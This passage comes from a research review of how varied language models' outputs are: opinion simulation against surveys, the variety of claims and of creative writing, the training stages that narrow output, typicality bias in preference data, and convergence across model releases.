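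Applying the best single temperature to the original model reduced the distance to 0.17, so a good part of the error was overconfidence. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced the distance to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey results in advance.

Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on others, and it improved in nearly every combination. Training on politics, for example, gave one of the largest improvements on questions about trust in institutions. Jo attributes the differences in improvement to how closely the topics are related. Some of the general improvement may instead come from the model learning to spread its probability more widely on any survey question, which would help even on unrelated topics.

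The model had more trouble without a list of answers. Jo also trained it on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered questions such as "Besides books, name something people read." The average total variation distance on new questions fell only from about 0.74 to 0.67. For 20% of these questions, the trained model still produced none of the answers people gave.

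The *Family Feud* training also had side effects. The model cut off about a third of its short stories, and its jokes were more varied than before but lacked punchlines. Training on OpinionQA left ordinary conversation unchanged but lowered scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These results all come from one very small model, and larger models might be less affected.

### Variation hidden by averages

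A model can match a population's overall answers while misrepresenting every group within it. Suppose a population has two equally large groups. In group A, 70% support a policy, and in group B, 30% do, so overall support is 50%. A model that always answers yes when playing a member of A, and no when playing a member of B, also gives 50% support overall. The total variation distance between the model's answers and the real ones is 0 for the population but 0.3 for each group. The model shows no disagreement within either group and widens the difference between them from 40 percentage points to 100.

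Comparing mean answers has a similar problem. If half of a group strongly agrees with a statement and half strongly disagrees, the average on a five-point scale is 3. A model that always gives the neutral answer has the same average, even though nobody in the group chose that answer. Sorensen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing whole distributions for clearly specified groups.

Meister and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in their survey about books. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models playing Democrats answered "very likely" 25% of the time, compared with 12% for actual Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Showing the models the group's actual answers to five similar questions greatly reduced the error. Measuring only the pooled answers can miss two kinds of misrepresentation that Dhingra describes: stereotyping, which reduces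 a group to fixed associations, and erasure, in which the group hardly appears in the output.

SimBench also tests how well models simulate particular groups. Five leading models scored between 1.3 and 4.6 points lower when they simulated a specific group than when they simulated the general population on the same questions. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 points for men and women. Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the loss on typical questions is probably smaller.

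The benchmark defines each group by one characteristic, such as age or religion, so a model could match older people and religious people separately while misrepresenting people who are both. Combining characteristics leaves too few survey respondents for reliable percentages.

### The variety of claims in long answers

A survey fixes the possible answers in advance. An essay about the Berlin Wall can make any number of claims, so researchers have to extract the claims before they can compare their variety. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, did this for 27 models and 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop:

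1. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests on each topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic.
2. Llama 3.1 70B split the answers into about 70 million separate claims.
3. An automatic procedure grouped the claims by two-way entailment, comparing each new claim only with the six most similar earlier ones. It then broke up very large groups.
4. The researchers calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

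They used entailment because a claim and its opposite can have similar embeddings. For example, a sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the same sentence with "not" added have an embedding similarity of 0.94.

The study also corrected for incomplete samples. If two samples contain the same number of claims, the one from a narrow model covers more of that model's range than the one from a varied model does, which makes the narrow model look better by comparison. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated each sample's coverage with a refinement of the Good-Turing formula and trimmed the samples to equal coverage.

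#### Models and web search

For comparison, the researchers extracted claims from up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. The web pages averaged an effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. This made the web pages 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 about 16% less varied than the web pages. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), which publicized the study in September, mistakenly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied.

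The true gap is probably larger, because the samples from the web were often less complete than those from the models. But very few people read 40 pages about a topic or send a chatbot 200 requests about it, so the comparison is about what many users would see between them. It is weak evidence of what one user learns from a single search or conversation.

Retrieval, which gives a model passages from web pages to use in its answer, raised the average effective number from about 940 to about 1,600. The gain was larger for topics with more varied search results, including topics about the United States. The searches ran in the US region, so the sources may have covered some other countries less well.

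Larger models produced fewer distinct claims. Small models averaged about 220 more than medium-sized ones, and large models about 190 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same material. Alternatively, small models may make more false claims, which the study counted the same as true ones. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between the two explanations. On SimBench, larger models were better at estimating the range of human answers, so estimating variety and producing it seem to be different abilities.

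Variety has increased over time in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This is an exception to the many findings of repetition, but it concerns claims pooled over 200 different requests. A model could make more varied claims across those requests and still give nearly the same answer each time a user repeats one of them.

The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia pages in English and in the local language, for topics tied to one of eight countries outside the United States. The claims represented the English pages significantly better than the local ones for five countries, and the reverse held for none.

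### Epistemic diversity

The researchers in Copenhagen use "epistemic diversity" to mean the variety of claims. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (ICML 2026), Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar use the term for the range of valid answers, explanations and lines of reasoning that a model makes available. They distinguish it from the representation of groups. If three communities each know three different things, a system that reports one from each represents all the communities but leaves out two-thirds of what they know.

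One study asked ten models to write about a well-known member of a profession and to give mathematical proofs. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but in an example with ten samples per model, the models gave only Euclid's. When asked for a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. Many physicists on the list aren't famous, which lowers the percentage, but that doesn't explain why ten requests about a profession produced only two to four different names on average.

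Models could name many more people when asked differently. Kirsten and colleagues compared ten separate requests with three other ways of getting ten answers. Asking for alternatives in the same conversation and telling the model to exclude earlier names each produced a median of more than 80 additional valid names across all the prompts. Asking for several people in a single request produced a median of 51.

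When asked repeatedly for more names, the model failed to add a new valid one in 22% of the rounds, usually because it repeated a name it had been told to exclude. With Qwen 2.5, 71% of the names were invalid. A long list obtained this way therefore needs checking before anyone treats it as evidence of breadth.

### Should a model give views in proportion?

A model that imitates a population is useful for testing a draft survey or forecasting a vote. Whether a general assistant should imitate one is disputed, and even the researchers who measure this imitation have doubts. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe of model behavior and warn against indiscriminately optimizing models for it.

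One objection is that proportional sampling reproduces prejudice. If 20% of a population holds a hostile view of a minority, a model that matches the population will express that view to one user in five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers. In the 50/30/20 example, removing the third answer and rescaling the others gives 62.5% and 37.5%. The total variation distance from the population is then 0.2, so leaving the view out worsens the model's score. Limiting the distribution also requires someone to decide which views are unreasonable, and people disagree about that.

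Proportional sampling can also give false claims undue credibility. If a fifth of the public believes that a safe vaccine causes a disease, a model that matches public opinion will tell a fifth of its users that it does. Matching opinion only on questions that evidence cannot settle works for a question about the right level of taxation, but many political questions mix facts with values. When answering a question about climate policy, a model should give everyone the same facts, whatever the public believes, and vary only the judgments about costs and priorities.

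The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a person who asks once gets one opinion and no sign that the next person may get another. A model that splits its answers 50/30/20 among three views is balanced only across many conversations, which helps someone studying the model far more than someone seeking advice from it.

#### Several views in one answer

Overton pluralism avoids this problem by putting the main views in the same answer. A model could explain that about half of people trust scientists a lot, three in ten trust them somewhat and one in five not at all, and give the reasons for each position. Meister and colleagues found that models describe a distribution better than they sample from it, which also favors this approach. The stated percentages were still off by more than 0.2 on average, so a model should look up the actual survey when it can.

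An answer in this format can still create false balance if it gives a fringe view as much space as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues propose stating how much support or certainty each view has, though they note that models have struggled to do this well. The format also makes answers longer and is a poor fit for someone who wants a decision.

If every user gets the same summary, they all miss any view it omits. Jiang and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to similar outputs could make human thought more uniform. Kirsten and colleagues cite work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which research communities that agree too quickly can settle on an inferior theory, while those that maintain several positions for a time do better in the long run. This is a reason to keep some variation in the examples and arguments used across answers, even when each answer presents several views.

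*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two tests of how well a single answer covers the range of opinion. Overton-Bench uses human judgments to measure what share of the viewpoints on a question an answer represents. PluralEval extracts individual opinions from online-style crowd discussions, groups them, and has a model judge which groups of opinions an answer expresses.

Coverage can mean the share of views that an answer includes or the share of people who hold those views. An answer that presents only the two most common of the three views on trusting scientists covers 67% of the views but 80% of the people. Neither figure detects false balance, because adding a view never lowers coverage, however few people hold it. An answer that listed every opinion ever expressed would score perfectly, so a useful test also has to count the unreasonable views an answer includes.

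Models can also learn to include more perspectives in their answers. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, used one model to summarize the outputs of several others, each representing a community. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

A fair target for such training is probably lower than full coverage, since no person mentions every view either. Majer and colleagues' 2026 study of book reviews accounts for this by comparing the models' reviews with an equally large held-out set of human reviews. If 50 human reviews together express 70% of the known perspectives on a book, 50 model reviews should be expected to express 70% as well.

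## Creative work: what training narrows and how models compare with people

A writing tool can improve every story and still make the stories less varied as a group. Suppose ten people each write a short story. Working alone, they come up with ten different plots, and readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average. With a chatbot's help, the average rises to 7, but six of the stories share a plot. The group now has five distinct plots instead of ten, and the effective number of plots falls from 10 to 3.4.

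In an early experiment with GPT-4 (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), writers who received ideas from the model produced stories that judges considered more creative and better written than those of people working alone, but the assisted stories were also more alike. The experiment used only one model. If other models produced different ideas, writers could restore the lost variety by each using a different model.

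### Seven models and 102 people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave three standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The Alternate Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an object such as a fork. Forward Flow asks for a chain of words, each prompted by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used one model from each of seven developers, so that models with a common origin would not inflate the similarity between models' answers.

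Both scores below come from embeddings. Originality measures how far one person's or one model's answers are from the prompt or from one another. Variety is the average distance between answers to the same prompt from two different people or two different models.

| Test | Originality: models | People | Variety: models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
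| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Models were slightly more original than people on two tests and slightly less original on the third, but their answers were much less varied on all three. The effect sizes for variety, which are the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, were 2.2, 2.0 and 1.4. If distances follow bell curves of equal width, an effect of 2.2 means that two random people differ more than two random models about 94% of the time. The effect for originality on Alternate Uses was only 0.1, which gives 53% by the same reasoning. Seven models make 21 pairs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to the choice of models.

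Wenger and Kenett also checked other explanations. Models might look alike because they phrase things alike, so the researchers compared only one-word answers. The effect on Alternate Uses remained but shrank from 2.2 to 1.1. The online participants might have used chatbots, so the researchers compared them with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common. The in-person group was more varied on Alternate Uses but less varied on the other two tests, so the online sample was not unusually uniform.

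On a longer list of objects, models from different developers scored 0.445 for variety, barely more than the 0.441 for five Llama models. Demanding bold, novel answers in the system prompt and promising $200 for the best score raised variety on Alternate Uses from 0.459 to 0.576, still far below the human score of 0.738. Even demanding bland answers raised it, to 0.492. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), reaches the same overall conclusion.

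The Divergent Association Task shows most clearly how the two scores can differ. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) cite research in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' word lists. "Ocean" is a good choice for any one list because it is unrelated to most other nouns. A score calculated from one list at a time doesn't fall when the same word appears in nearly all the others.

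Whether models beat people on individual originality depends on the test and the people. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed studies through June 2026 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* and report that models outscored the average person in most independent comparisons, with effect sizes from about 0.5 to 2.6. The advantage depends partly on models listing more ideas, and the best people still outscore them. Patel and colleagues cite a comparison of 9,198 people with 215,542 model answers, in which people scored slightly higher on the Divergent Association Task.

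#### Plots that come back

*Echoes in AI* (2025), by Weijia Xu and colleagues, examines fiction rather than word lists, using stories by people, GPT-4 and Llama 3. Given the beginning of a story, a model writes alternative continuations, and the method measures how often the story's actual next events appear in them. Events that rarely appear get a high "Sui Generis" score.

Human stories scored significantly higher than model stories in both collections tested. As the method revealed more of a model's story, more of the remaining plot appeared in the alternatives. For human stories, the alternatives only occasionally included an upcoming plot element, and then only near the beginning. After an unexpected turn, model stories often returned immediately to predictable events, while human stories often stayed unpredictable.

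However, this score favors people because it measures distance from what a language model would write. A plot that half of all human writers would choose could still score well. Comparing each human story with many human continuations of the same opening would show how often people repeat one another.

Repetition in raw model output may also not carry over into what people publish. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examines 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. Vocabulary widened by 18.9% on a measure that adjusts for length, and variation in sentence length hardly changed. The paper's likely explanation is that researchers adopt language models unevenly and edit the output. However, the study covers only academic papers, and a wider vocabulary doesn't rule out a narrower range of ideas.

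### Which stage of training removes variety

West and Potts (2025) state the basic contrast in their title, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, where "aligned" means post-trained. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) later studied which part of post-training is responsible, in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They followed three versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured the mean distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

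| Version | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Preference training (DPO) | Reward training | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but with different data. During SFT, Think learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data, more than the method, determines where the loss occurs.

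Their case is stronger than the table suggests because the developers started Instruct's fine-tuning from the Think model after its SFT stage, not from the base model. At that point 38% of the variety was left, and Instruct finished its own SFT stage with 62%, so that stage added variety. The −38 in the table combines a loss of 62 points on narrow data with a gain of 24 on broader data, which shows that SFT does not always narrow a model.

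The order of the stages also matters, because an early stage has more variety to remove. Preference training removed 23 of Instruct's remaining 62 points, or 37%, about the same proportion as the 38% lost by the end of SFT. Order can't explain everything, since the same stage removed only about a tenth of the variety Think had left.

On story writing, the base model's 16 answers had a Vendi score of 6.9, while Think's and Instruct's scored about 2.6. Their stories became more alike in content but not in wording. For Think, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. GPT-4.1 mini preferred these stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

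Losing some kinds of variety does not harm users. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than a tenth of the decline in variety on one set of programming tasks remained, because most of the base model's extra variety had consisted of mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained. Stories have no answer key, so they can't be separated in this way, and nobody knows how much of the variety lost in the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 was bad writing.

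#### Evidence that points to fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned six models, three of which had no earlier post-training. On short stories, ordinary fine-tuning roughly doubled self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, for five of the six. For a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, it rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, while a judge model's quality rating rose from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5. The exception was Qwen3 8B, whose earlier training still affected its answers.

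They attribute the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new examples and forgetting some of what it learned before. Their remedy changes the penalty that fine-tuning minimizes. The usual penalty for a token with probability p is −log p. Focal loss, one of the methods they build on, multiplies this by a factor such as (1 − p)². The factor is 0.01 for a token the model gives a probability of 0.9 and 0.81 for one at 0.1, so training concentrates on what the model has not yet learned.

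The other ingredient limits overconfidence by training a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities to match the examples, which leaves the original probabilities flatter. For example, if sharpening means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, the model only has to give two tokens 75% and 25% for the sharpened copy to give them 90% and 10%. In theory, the best solution is the same as ordinary training followed by a higher temperature, but Klypa and Cherednichenko argue that fine-tuning is too short to reach that solution and produces a different one.

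With the combined method, the Mistral model's self-BLEU on stories was 12.7, close to the base model's 11.4, and quality was 4.6. Diversity recovered less fully on short instructions, where self-BLEU was 12.7 for the base model, 44.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.2 with the new method. Self-BLEU measures only wording, but the new method also gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench. Fine-tuning can therefore avoid at least part of the loss of diversity.

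*The One-Word Census* (2026), which compares the one-word answers of 105 models, also finds that the largest shift toward common answers comes at supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in the three model families with copies available from intermediate training stages. The answers that became more frequent were ones the base model already favored. One source can be identified in OLMo. Its fine-tuning data includes a model-written tool that returns the word most models give, and OLMo first gives that word after SFT.

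#### Where the studies disagree

Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the steepest loss of diversity in storytelling to preference training, and other work that attributes the loss in creative tasks to the reward step. The OLMo-2 results described earlier are also mixed, with the larger loss at SFT in the 7-billion-parameter model and at preference training in the 13-billion-parameter model.

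To see how much different models resemble each other, Qiu and colleagues compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another model with public copies from each stage. The distance between the two models' embeddings was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after preference training and 0.164 after reward training. Preference training therefore brought the content of the two models closer together, even though much of the narrowing within Olmo 3 had already happened during SFT. At the same time, the models' openings, closings and use of headers grew less alike.

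Of the training stages, SFT has the most evidence of reducing diversity, but that evidence comes largely from fine-tuning on narrow or model-written examples. A developer who uses broad, human-written examples might see most of the reduction at a later stage. None of these studies covers the private training of a leading commercial model.

### Typicality bias

The 2025 paper *Verbalized Sampling* looks for a cause in the people who compare answers for preference training. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this habit into their work, they will prefer the more conventional of two equally good answers, and training will reward conventional text. The paper calls this typicality bias and models it as

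reward = true quality + α log P_base(answer) + noise

P_base is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. A positive α means that raters favor typical text. Preference training usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is then

P_trained(answer) ∝ P_base(answer)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

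If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels out. Without bias, γ would be 1 and training would leave those answers in their original proportions. With a positive α, training raises their probabilities to a power above 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the first joke's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.97. A small preference for familiar answers can thus make a model repeat one of several equally good answers almost every time.

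#### The test on preference data

The paper estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset where people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, and the paper checked whether the more typical one was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 when typicality was measured with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the base version of GLM 4.5.

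This is good evidence that raters favor predictable text, but weaker evidence that they favor it because it is predictable. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer or better organized, and clear writing is often easier to predict. So some of what the paper counts as bias may be a preference for quality that the correctness rating does not measure.

The size of the effect is also doubtful, so the formula explains the direction of the change better than its extent. The paper measured typicality in HelpSteer as log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average log probability per token, the effect on an answer of N tokens is only α/(βN). For three jokes of 20 tokens each, γ would be about 1.3 instead of 6.7, and the first joke's share would rise only to 55%.

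Typicality bias also cannot directly explain narrowing that occurs before any preference training, as in Olmo 3 Think. It could still contribute indirectly when fine-tuning examples come from other assistant models, because preference training has already made those models' text more conventional.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* counters the narrowing by changing the prompt. In the paper's example, a model asked five separate times for a joke about coffee tells the same joke each time, but it gives five different jokes when asked once for five jokes with their probabilities. Quality drops when a single list gets too long, so users who want more answers repeat the request. Asking only for answers below a stated probability also pushes the model toward less usual ones.

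The paper tested this on 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from asking directly, improved human ratings by 25.7%, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. More capable models benefited more.

#### An old distribution or a new one

According to the paper, the method restores the variety the model had before post-training because each prompt has its own most likely reply. For "tell me a joke", that reply is one particular joke, but for a request for jokes with probabilities, it is a distribution that resembles what the model learned from its training text.

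The evidence supports a more modest claim. The diversity figure measures only how varied the outputs are, so a model could match the base model's diversity with an entirely different set of jokes. The paper's own example also looks more like a selection made for variety than a reflection of how often each answer appears in ordinary text. Asked to name a US state, the model lists California at 0.25, Alaska at 0.17, Maine at 0.15, Vermont at 0.12 and South Dakota at 0.11. Maine and Vermont together get a higher probability than California, but it would be surprising if they came up more often in the training data.

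Much of the benefit of asking for a list of answers with probabilities may come from the list itself, since models tend not to repeat themselves within a list. Liu and colleagues compared several prompts that didn't ask for probabilities and found that requesting all the answers at once gave the most varied set. To separate the two effects, a researcher would compare lists with and without probabilities and check both, answer by answer, against a large sample from the base model.

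Changing the prompt always changes the output distribution, so the practical question is whether the new prompt draws on alternatives the model had already learned. There is better evidence on this question. Schaeffer and colleagues found 37 different metaphors for time in the 750 new answers described earlier, but 26 appeared only in replies that offered several metaphors. The models clearly had other metaphors available, and the format of the reply determined whether a user saw them.

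This conflicts with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that changes made when a model is used cannot solve the problem by themselves. They tested such changes mainly by turning off Think's written reasoning, which made stories slightly more varied but did not restore variety on most tasks. That result gives little evidence about prompts that request a list.

Better prompts may still help a single user more than a population of users, because every user might get the same list of ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that certain prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models remained similar and focused heavily on digital technology. A test of the prompting method for wide use should therefore count how many new ideas each additional list adds.

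### A million poems

Small samples can't show what a model rarely does. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (October 2026), Matthews and Hamilton collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 open-weight models. Nineteen models each wrote a prompt for every combination of 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, which made 70,680 prompts. Each of the 16 models then wrote one poem per prompt.

The models relied heavily on stock words. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the smallest Ministral model used it in 65%. Other habits were specific to one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26% to 53% of poems by the Gemma models but in at most 2% of those by any other model, and GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66%. Ministral models opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

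All the models also had a long tail of rarer choices. Even the model that rhymed the fewest different words within two lines of each other rhymed 3,794, and the one that rhymed the most reached 6,929. Larger models rhymed more words in total, but not a clearly larger share of their vocabulary. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models have large poetic vocabularies but underuse them.

To measure this concentration, they ranked each model's content words by how many poems contained them and calculated what share of the total the top 1% of words covered. They did the same for pairs of rhyming words and for 1,442 published poems by people.

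| Share covered by the top 1% | Models | Human poems |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | 46% to 62% | 25% |
| Rhyming pairs | 31% to 50% | 12% |

#### Whether the comparison is fair

Each model's collection is about 49 times as large as the human one, and this measure tends to rise with collection size. A larger collection contains more rare words, so 1% of its vocabulary is more words and includes more of the common ones.

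The share of text made up by a poet's most common 1% of words can change with the number of poems counted, even if the poet's habits stay the same. Suppose a poet takes half of all content words from 400 stock words and half from 50,000 rarer ones, with every word in a group equally likely and 50 content words in each poem. In 1,442 poems, about 26,000 different words appear, and the most common 1%, about 260 words, make up roughly 35% of all content words used. In 70,680 poems, practically all 50,400 words appear, and the most common 1% is 504 words, which include every stock word and make up about 50%.

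The numbers in this example are invented, but the 15-point difference is not much smaller than the 21-point gap between the human poems and the least concentrated model, so unequal size could explain a good part of that gap. Word fragments left over from processing, such as "eting" from "fle-eting", also widen the gap because they add to the count of rare words.

The human poems also come from many poets, whose habits partly cancel out when pooled, while each model's figure describes a single model. They are published work, probably much better than what most people would write. Matthews and Hamilton point out the difference in size and the high standard, and treat the human figures as an approximate reference.

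A better test would draw 1,442 poems at random from each model, with the same mix of forms, subjects and lengths as the human ones, recalculate the shares, and repeat this many times. Until someone does this, figures that don't depend on the size of the collection, such as the share of poems containing "light", are safer evidence. Calculating the same share for the human poems would give a simple comparison.

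#### Whether the variety is really unused

The study shows that the models can produce many words and rhymes they seldom use, but not that someone who repeats a request would encounter them. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the long tail of rare words and rhymes combines the output distributions of 70,680 different prompts. A poem about incarceration is likely to mention cells, and one about the sea won't, even if the model would write nearly the same poem every time for each subject.

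The tail is also of limited use to a user because its words appear so rarely. If a word has a one in 70,680 chance of appearing in a poem, a reader would need about 212,000 poems for a 95% chance of seeing it. Some of the tail consists of mistakes, such as "dimened" and "unrelentless", so the number of rare words overstates the number of good alternatives. Matthews and Hamilton did not measure the quality of the poems.

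The claim that models have unused variety is most convincing when it means that a different request can bring out different writing. Matthews and Hamilton themselves advise users to make unusual, specific requests, and the menus of metaphors support this. When a plain request is repeated many times, a model may have little usable variety left, even if its vocabulary is large.

### Three years of releases

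Patel and colleagues asked whether models are becoming more alike. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts covered ten objects from the Alternate Uses Task and Infinity-Chat100, the 100 open-ended requests from the Artificial Hivemind study. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 1 and top-p 1. They sorted the models into nine consecutive release periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period.

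The distance fell on both sets. On Alternate Uses, it fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last, with a fitted drop of 0.014 per period, or about 22% over the whole span. On Infinity-Chat100, it fell from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, with a fitted drop of 0.0017 per period, or about 4% over the whole span.

To keep providers with many models from dominating, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, choosing one model at random from each provider in each period. The trend was downward every time, so the result does not depend on which models represent a provider. However, all the repetitions used the same prompts and the same embedding model.

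The steep fall on Alternate Uses was measured on ten prompts, with each model's list of uses reduced to a single embedding. Changes in the length or format of the lists could explain some of the fall. Early models may also have differed partly because they made different mistakes, as the base version of Olmo 3 did on programming tasks. The fall on everyday requests is much smaller, though it was more visible from 2025 onward.

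In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of 15 open-weight models from 2024 to 2026, whether models became more alike depended on the measure. The embedding distance between models fell by 10.0%, which agrees with Patel and colleagues. But the distance rose by 9.6% when Qiu and colleagues matched answers sentence by sentence, a method that tracked human judgments of meaning better. Two measures of shared wording also showed models becoming slightly less alike. The models may have converged on the same broad themes while differing more in the details.

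The three-year study used one answer per prompt, so it cannot show whether each model has become more repetitive. In the studies described earlier, Qiu and colleagues found that models had become more repetitive, while Wright and colleagues found that claims had become more varied, though across differently worded requests.

Patel and colleagues measured how much models differ from one another, not how original each one is, so their data don't establish their suggestion that models are becoming less creative. There is some evidence that individual models are becoming more original. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* reports that larger models did better on word association and writing tasks, though the gains shrank as size increased. The result held after adjusting for model family and temperature. The paper compares models by size rather than release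 date, so it supports an upward trend over time only to the extent that newer models are also larger.

Both trends can be real, because a model can learn to give a better answer while other models learn to give the same one. To track the trends separately, researchers would have to give every new release the same prompts, draw many answers to each, and score both originality and variety. *The One-Word Census* proposes the version of this that takes the least work, which is to ask each new model the same short set of questions.
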